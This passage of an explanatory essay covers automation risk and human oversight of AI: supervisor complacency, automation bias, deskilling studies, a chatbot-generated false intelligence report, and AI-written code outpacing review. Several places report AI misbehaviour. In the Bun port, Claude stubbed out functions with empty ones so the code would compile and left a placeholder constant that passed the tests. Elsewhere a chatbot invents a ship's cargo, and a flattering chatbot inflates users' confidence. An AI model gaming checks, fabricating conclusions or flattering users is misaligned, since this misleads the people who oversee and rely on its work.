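The word "inevitable" makes the theory hard to refute. If a plant has run safely for 40 years, a defender of the theory can always answer that its accident hasn't happened yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained in 1999 that the theory's concepts were ill-defined and it had no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Without such criteria, an investigator may be tempted to call a system complex because it failed.

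A claim about accident rates is easier to check. Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* describes a study from 2000 in which Wolf built an index of oil refineries' complexity from the number of processing units, pipes and junctions. Complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases, fires and explosions. This supports Perrow, but a refinery with more pipes also has more places to leak, so interactions between parts may not have caused all of the extra accidents.

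In a software experiment, Sammarco asked 32 people to use a more complex and a less complex version of a simulated lighting system. They found the more complex version less predictable, harder to follow and harder to use. Five of the 15 measures of complexity he tried were related to these ratings. The experiment connects complexity with confusion, which can lead to accidents, but it didn't measure accidents.

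The evidence gives some support to the idea that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely. It doesn't show that any particular system will have a serious accident in its lifetime, or that engineers can't reduce the risk.

AI companies could test Perrow's theory on their own agents. Before releasing an agent, they could record how many other programs it can affect and how long a person has to cancel its actions. If the theory is right, agents that can affect many programs and leave little time to cancel should have more accidents per task, and more of those accidents should involve parts that all worked as intended. If some companies had few accidents with such agents because of their training and procedures, that would support high-reliability theory. Either test would require counting the tasks that agents complete without trouble, and Cyera's list of 188 damaging incidents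 has no such count.

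## Why do human supervisors miss the errors of automated systems?

Organisations that adopt an automated system often ask a person to watch it and step in if something goes wrong. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this job is harder than it looks. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, but researchers now cite it in work on cars, aircraft and AI.

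Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a job because they think people do it slowly or unreliably, then leave people with whatever the engineers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator has to check that the system is working and take over when it isn't.

People are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face and report when it made a double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. A plant can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, though Bainbridge observed that people can copy numbers without taking in what they mean.

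Automation can also hide a fault. If a tank has a slow leak, a controller can keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve a little wider each hour. The operator sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open and the level starts to drop, and by then there may be little time to act.

Bainbridge saw a further problem when a computer makes decisions by weighing more information than a person can. Its supervisor can't redo the calculation and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The problem is worse with a neural network, because even its engineers usually can't explain why it produced a particular output.

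### Complacency and bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less when it has usually been right, as when a nurse stops looking at a drip because the pump's alarm is silent. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, as when a nurse reads in a patient's notes that he is allergic to a drug but gives it to him anyway because the software recommended it.

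Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the best-known experiment on complacency in 1993. In a simple flight simulator, volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the computer missed. They caught about a third of them when the computer's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low.

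In a second experiment, volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the faults. So people could spot the faults, but in the earlier experiment steering and managing fuel took up their attention, and they had little reason to look away from those tasks when the computer behaved predictably.

The self-driving Uber that killed a person in 2018 had a safety driver to supervise it. American investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. The company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

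Automation bias can affect professionals even when contrary evidence is in front of them. In a 1998 study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots in a simulator received a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed that the engine was normal. The pilots shut it down anyway, although they had said in a questionnaire that such a message wouldn't be enough by itself to establish a fire. Many of them later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared.

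Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010. They concluded that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. People may not look at contrary evidence, or may look at it without taking it in. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. They found that practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training, instructions and working in a team don't prevent bias.

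### Why a better machine can get worse supervision

Suppose a machine handles 10,000 cases and makes 50 errors. Its supervisor catches 90% of them, so she misses 5. Engineers then improve the machine so that it makes only 5 errors in the same number of cases. If she still caught 90%, she would miss 0.5 on average. But if she has come to trust the machine and now catches only 30%, she misses 3.5 on average. The number of errors she misses has fallen by less than a third, even though the machine makes a tenth as many.

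The calculation is:

missed errors = machine errors × (1 − share the supervisor catches)

| Machine errors in 10,000 cases | Missed if she catches 90% | Missed if she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 35 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Making a machine more accurate could let more errors through if its supervisor then catches a smaller share of them. If the machine makes 10 errors instead of 50, but her catch rate drops from 90% to 30%, she misses 7 errors instead of 5. With that drop, the machine's errors would have to fall by more than a factor of seven before fewer got through.

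These catch rates are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a drop. At 200 cases a day, she used to come across an error about once a day and now comes across one about every two working weeks. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for particular objects, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had no automated help, so rarity can reduce detection even when people are not relying on a machine.

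The human-factors researcher Neville Moray questioned whether this behaviour should be called complacency. A supervisor with several jobs has to divide her attention, and it makes sense to spend less of it on a system that seldom fails. She will miss some failures even if she divides her time as well as possible. On this view, a missed error doesn't show that she was careless. To show that, an investigator would have to work out how often she should have checked, given how often the system fails and how much harm a failure does.

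Moray's objection is good, and it makes human supervision look less useful as a safeguard. If a sensible, conscientious person would miss many rare errors, telling supervisors to be more careful won't help much. The need for checking also depends on how much harm an error could do. A program that sorts holiday photographs hardly needs checking if it is rarely wrong, but a program that detects cancer needs checking even if its errors are just as rare.

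### Taking over without warning

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots had to fly the plane by hand at night, at about 35,000 feet.

One of the pilots pulled the nose up. The plane climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. A stall warning sounded, but the crew never recognised the stall. At one point the measured speed was so low that the computer treated it as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The airspeed readings had recovered within about a minute of the first fault, but the plane hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected,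 killing all 228 people on board.

Unlike the volunteers in the flight simulator, this crew did not overlook a failure of the automation. The autopilot disconnected as its designers intended, and the crew noticed at once. They failed at the other task that Bainbridge described, which was taking over. She had pointed out that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The co-pilots had seconds, and part of what they needed to know was missing or misleading. French investigators also found that they had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. (Whether people lose such skills by relying on automation is a separate question.)

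Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely, so the handover did not make the disaster inevitable. Flying has also become much safer as airlines have automated it over the decades. This is compatible with Bainbridge's argument, because automation can prevent many ordinary accidents while making a few emergencies harder to handle.

### Radiologists and wrong advice

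In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. Beside each mammogram was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but had been chosen by the researchers. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

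| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the advice was right. Wrong advice made all of them less accurate, but experience gave some protection, since the very experienced radiologists still got more than twice as many ratings right as the inexperienced ones.

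The experiment compared right advice with wrong advice, so these figures don't measure how the radiologists would have done without advice. A wrong rating may be only one step from the correct one on the scale, so it isn't always a missed cancer. The radiologists also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

People trained in how AI works can still be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group.

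Sánchez counts this trial as evidence that relying on AI can harm doctors' performance, but rates the evidence of harm as weaker than the evidence of benefit. The physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to this harm after 20 hours of training. Because all of them had taken the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found that users of language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes relied on an answer even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". If they are right, helping people spot errors won't always be enough, because some will accept errors they notice. Defense One also describes a Princeton paper which found that a flattering chatbot can give people false confidence in what they already believe.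 If a supervisor asks such a chatbot to confirm her first impression, its agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right than she thinks.

### A screening trial in which AI helped

The strongest contrary evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other, software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas, and most of the lower-risk mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two.

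Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, while their reading workload fell by 44%. The workload fell mainly because most mammograms no longer needed a second reader.

If the radiologists had relaxed and missed cancers that the software also missed, many of those cancers should have come to light before the next screening, as what doctors call interval cancers. The trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group with AI and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence against a large increase in missed cancers.

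The two kinds of cancer can be combined to estimate how many of the known cancers the screening caught:

- With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = about 80%
- Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

The researchers assigned women to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had similar numbers of cancers, but doctors found about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the group with AI. Some of these extra cancers would probably have been found later without AI. Others might never have caused any trouble, so finding them could lead to unnecessary treatment. The trial did not measure this, or whether fewer women died of breast cancer. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so false alarms did not increase with AI.

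MASAI and the experiment with 27 radiologists are compatible. The experiment measured what happens when advice is wrong, and the trial measured the overall result with a real program that was presumably wrong much less often. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would rate 75% of mammograms correctly without help. With the experiment's figures, rounded, right advice raises this to 80% and wrong advice lowers it to 20%. If a share e of the advice is wrong, the gains and losses balance when:

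5 × (1 − e) = 55 × e

This gives e = 1/12, or about 8%. The advice helps overall only if it is wrong less often than that. The 75% is a guess, but the calculation shows how doctors can do better with the software even when its wrong advice badly misleads them.

The trial's design may also have helped. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the software selected the cases where a second reading was most likely to be useful. This is a very different job from waiting for a rare failure. But MASAI doesn't show how often the radiologists corrected the software, so it supports this way of combining people and AI more than human supervision itself.

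Colonoscopy trials also found a benefit. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients in which software highlighted growths during the examination. The software raised the share of patients with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later got cancer.

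Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a randomised trial of harder, open-ended diagnoses, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The test used written cases, which leave out much of a doctor's work, but the physicians evidently failed to benefit from a lot of correct advice. Telling them to trust the model less would probably not have improved their scores. A good supervisor has to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, rather than distrust it in general.

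### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military began preparing to act on it.

Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* describes what unnamed sources told CNN. Four said that the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. The chatbot had misidentified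 the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

This second step made the error harder to notice. Someone who sees a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, can read the question that prompted it, and may remember that chatbots invent things. Readers of a standard report have reason to think that a trained analyst has weighed the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report had the usual format and that commanders treated it as accurate. Their trust was reasonable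 if they didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the main claim.

Passing a report through several people gives less protection if each assumes that someone else has already checked it. Suppose three people each catch half the errors they look for. If they check independently, one error in eight (½ × ½ × ½) gets past all three. If the second and third people trust the first instead of checking, half the errors get through. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo would have given later readers a reason to check for themselves.

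The incident is also an example of human supervision working, though only just. Officials had a chance to look again because aircraft and boarding teams take time to get into position. In Perrow's terms, the system still had some slack. A computer system that fired on the ship as soon as the report arrived would have given officials no chance to look again.

Some of the story remains uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is a judgement about how China would have responded. Boarding the ship would have been a serious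 act, but nobody can know whether it would have led to fighting.

The sources thought that other analysts could make the same mistake. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports their view that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This view is only an impression, but it resembles the result with the radiologists. Some officials also said that AI was increasing the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and that the government had no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Comparing the chatbot's answer with the original manifest was the earliest chance to catch the error, and an analyst under that pressure has less time to make such a comparison.

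## Does relying on AI erode people's own skills?

A supervisor who notices that a machine has failed may have to do the job herself. Relying on AI could leave her unable to do it, either because she lost the skill after a machine took over the work (deskilling) or because a machine did the work from the start and she never learned how (never-skilling). People can also do badly without a tool even though their skill is intact.

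A taxi driver who knew a city well may forget its streets after ten years of following satellite navigation, which is deskilling. A new driver who has always followed it may never learn the streets, which is never-skilling. But an experienced driver whose phone dies mid-journey may get lost only because she wasn't watching the signs, and may still find her way without a phone the next morning.

One bad result without AI therefore doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill. To find out, researchers must test people before they start using AI, and again once they have had time to readjust to working without it. They also need a similar group that never used AI, because skills change for other reasons too. To study never-skilling, they must compare beginners who learn with AI to beginners who learn without it.

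### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas and other growths. AI software can highlight them on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI software in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. If the two sets of patients were alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one more patient in every 17 after the software arrived.

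Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, though Sánchez reports a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers told GI & Hepatology News, in comments that The Hospitalist carried, that they saw the drop in several centres and among most of the endoscopists.

According to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, once the centres had the software, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without AI. Otherwise, doctors might have saved the software for the patients most likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer to find in everyone else. But random assignment doesn't make patients seen after the software arrived comparable with those seen before, because the season, the mix of patients or something else at the centres may have changed. The study also had no group of doctors who went without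 AI throughout.

Sánchez sorts claims about medical AI into four grades: demonstrated, signal, hypothesis and normative proposal. Randomised trials support the claim that AI raises detection while doctors are using it, so Sánchez grades it as demonstrated. The claim that doctors detect less without AI after using it routinely is graded as a signal, because it rests on one study whose design doesn't rule out other explanations.

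The title of the Polish paper mentions deskilling, but the researchers' explanation is mostly about effort. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, quotes their view that regular users may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they make decisions without AI. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully when there are no boxes. She would then still have the skill but not be fully using it. Three months also seems a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to forget what an adenoma looks like.

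### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics as they worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study found neither a lasting gain in detection nor a loss, although the researchers had expected AI to improve detection and the improvement to last.

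| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| When the later unaided colonoscopies took place | While doctors used AI for other patients | After doctors had stopped using AI |
| What the doctors had to find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
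| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found polyps in 39.5% of patients while using AI and in 36.3% later. More than half of the group's gain seemed to last, but mainly because three of the seven doctors, who had found relatively few polyps from the start, did only 56 of the last 476 colonoscopies. If all seven had kept exactly their starting rates, the group's rate would still have risen to 35.8%. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between doctors, showed no lasting change.

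Three of the experienced doctors got worse and three got better. Among the inexperienced doctors, three got worse, two got better and two stayed about the same.

### Why the results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues think timing is the most likely explanation. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors look less carefully only while they are used to having help, the Norwegian doctors could have recovered soon after losing it. Their final phase lasted months, so a few bad weeks at the start would hardly have affected the average.

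The two studies also counted different things. Any adenoma counted in Poland, however small, but the Norwegian researchers counted only polyps that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm across. In one of the randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than a centimetre, including many of 5 mm or less. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook the smallest growths, the Norwegian measure would miss most of the loss. (It would also miss the less important part of it, since very small growths seldom become cancerous.)

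The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the software too little to lose skill because of it. It didn't raise detection among the experienced ones, who found polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 26.7% with it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may dislike such tools, and some of them found the sound alert disturbing.

A trial can also miss a real loss because it has too few patients. The Norwegian researchers planned for 688 colonoscopies per phase in each group, enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The inexperienced doctors did only 476 in the last phase. The experienced doctors did 1,045, but even their result leaves a lot of room. Researchers compare such rates with an odds ratio:

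odds ratio = (patients with a find / patients without one, after) / (the same fraction, before)

The odds ratio for the experienced Norwegian doctors was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Starting from 28.3%, that interval covers anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. The Polish odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Both intervals include 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a smaller loss.

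The Norwegian study also had no comparison group without AI, so normal learning could have hidden some harm. On average, the inexperienced doctors did their last unaided colonoscopies about 17 months after their first. If they would normally have improved over that time, the lack of change could mean that AI held them back. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies.

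These studies make a temporary drop in performance more plausible than a permanent loss of skill. Sánchez found only the Polish study, so the grade of "signal" does not account for the Norwegian trial, which is a reason for even more caution. Even a temporary drop would matter to a hospital whose software fails for a day, because that day's patients would get a worse examination than if the hospital had never bought the software.

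### Programmers learning something new

Experiments on learning are easier to run because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of ready-made Python tools that none of them had used. All the programmers had 35 minutes and could read instructions and search the web. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

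Anthropic, which ran the study, reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. (The difference in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biggest gap was on questions about finding faults in code, the skill people most need when checking AI's work. Participants without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and probably learned from fixing them.

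These programmers hadn't lost skills they already had, so this is evidence of never-skilling. It affected experienced programmers too. More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

The researchers also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
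|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |

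People who used AI to understand the task scored about as well as those who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach. People who ask how the code works may be keener learners with or without AI, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions protects learning.

The assistant was GPT-4o, an older chatbot that people had to type questions to. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, which need less input, but they did not test this.

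### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already given the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

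People who had used AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Part of this gap came from a flaw that the researchers acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

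In the second experiment, the researchers used an easy test, which everyone took before getting any help, to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, with people solving 71% of the problems after using AI and 77% in the control group. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. A third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. People who had used AI answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while those who had never had it answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

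In the second experiment, the loss was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People who were offered AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89%. They did better than the control group, which also worked without AI, so they were probably more able or more determined from the start. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

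People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, but participants who copied answers missed the practice that the control group got, which is never-skilling on a small scale. They may also have lost patience. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder than before. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had much less reason to keep trying than a nurse calculating a dose would.

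### When the assistant teaches

In a study published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues split nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey into three groups. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Another used a tutor based on the same model, which had hints written by teachers and instructions not to give away the answer. The third had no AI.

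During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that never had AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as that group. The tutor avoided most or all of the harm, but students who used it saw no visible benefit in the exam from their much better practice.

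One study of doctors suggests that AI can improve training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI detection software and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, which they did without AI, those who had trained with the software found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%.

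The researchers think the software taught trainees to look carefully. Because it raises many false alarms, trainees have to inspect each marked spot and decide for themselves, unlike people using a chatbot that gives them a finished answer. The AI-trained doctors also seemed to take about a minute longer on each examination, though times were missing for 38% of patients.

The study included 6,000 patients but only six doctors, all at one centre, who were not randomly assigned to their training. Trainees' detection rates vary widely, from 14% to 36% in one study the researchers cite. If doctors typically differ from the average by 5 points, the averages of two groups of three will typically differ by about 4 points through luck alone (5 × √(1/3 + 1/3)). The observed difference of about 5 points is therefore weak evidence that the software made the doctors better.

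### Effects over years

The randomised experiments on learning would count as "demonstrated" under Sánchez's definitions, but only for the settings they tested. They show that people who let AI do a task can be worse at it straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues cite one randomised trial, by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had a more lasting disadvantage. None of these experiments followed people through years of work.

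In 2018 Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, published a study of accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade, the longest exposure in the research described here. Lenharo reports that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This looks much more like true deskilling than the Polish result does, because a lapse of attention wouldn't explain why someone no longer knows the steps. But it is a case study of one group, so it can't show how common such a loss is. The accountants had also stopped doing these tasks altogether, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still examining patients without AI.

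Longer use doesn't always come with a decline in skill. Pedersen and colleagues describe a study by Okumura and colleagues that followed endoscopists for three years after detection software was introduced. Their detection without AI held steady, and those who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve. But three years of practice could have caused that improvement or hidden some harm from the software, so this study can't settle the question either.

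Companies that sell AI have far more data about how people use it, but most of it doesn't show whether users are losing skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that usage records contain people's tasks and what they produced, but not whether they could now do the same work alone. A law firm might see its junior lawyers' contracts improve every year without finding out whether any of them could draft one unaided. Fan claims only that existing measurements can't show whether AI has eroded skills across the population.

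Fan proposes randomly varying whether AI gives people answers, hints or feedback, and linking their usage records, with their consent, to separate tests of what they can do alone. Sánchez suggests a similar trial for doctors, in which some training programmes would introduce AI early and others wouldn't, and trainees would later work through difficult cases without it. It would be hard to keep the group without AI from using it for years. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, even though the task lasted less than a day.

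## What happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it?

A programmer can lose track of a program that changes faster than she can read it, even if she keeps all her skills. Software companies are the clearest current example because AI already writes much of their code.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Google and OpenAI that AI writes at least 75% of their new code.

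These are the companies' own figures, and they depend on what is counted. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier claimed 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company's average was more like 50%. The share also seems to be lower elsewhere. Fortune (2026) described a study in *Science* that found AI had written about 29% of the American Python functions it examined on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

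Anthropic also says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, as HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes. But lines of code are a reasonable measure of how much there is to read. If an engineer used to spend two hours a day reading her colleagues' code, and they now produce eight times as much, she would need 16 hours a day to read it as carefully as before.

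Some people at AI companies say they no longer keep up with the work AI produces. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as writing, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bodkin and colleagues chose these remarks to support a proposal for more oversight, so they don't show how common the experience is.

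### A million lines in 11 days

Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He supervised the work alone and merged the result after 11 days. It cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

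The translation went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide.
2. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy would translate a file, two others would look for mistakes, and another would correct them.
3. The Rust compiler, which turns code into a program that can run and rejects some kinds of mistake, found about 16,000 errors. The copies of Claude fixed these too.
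4. The copies ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on the new version unchanged. Passing them was good evidence that the new Bun behaved the same as the old one in the situations the tests covered.

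Sumner lists 19 known cases, all since fixed, in which something that used to work broke. In one, the number of file names that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit. Claude had used a placeholder number, labeled a "stand-in" in a comment beside it. The tests passed, but a person who read that line would probably have asked what the real number should be.

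The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second without sleeping would take almost 12 days, longer than the whole project took. Sumner says he read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the two versions side by side, but doesn't say how much he left unread. He mostly supervised the process. For example, when he asked for code that would compile and Claude replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty ones, he changed the instructions for the copies of Claude that reviewed the code.

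Those reviewers caught real faults, including one that would have made Bun free the same piece of memory twice. But they were copies of the model that had written the code, so they may have tended to overlook the same things it did.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making the project look good. Some of his account can be checked. Willison (2026) searched Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which suggests the new Bun is running on millions of devices. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch and the new version fixes 128 bugs.

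The port is a good example of people using code that nobody has fully read, but a weaker example of people losing their understanding of the code. The new code follows the old code closely, so engineers who knew the old version can still find their way around. They could also run the old version to find out what the new one should do. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, and if the same model writes both the feature and its tests, both may contain the same mistake about what the feature should do.

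### Twice as many changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

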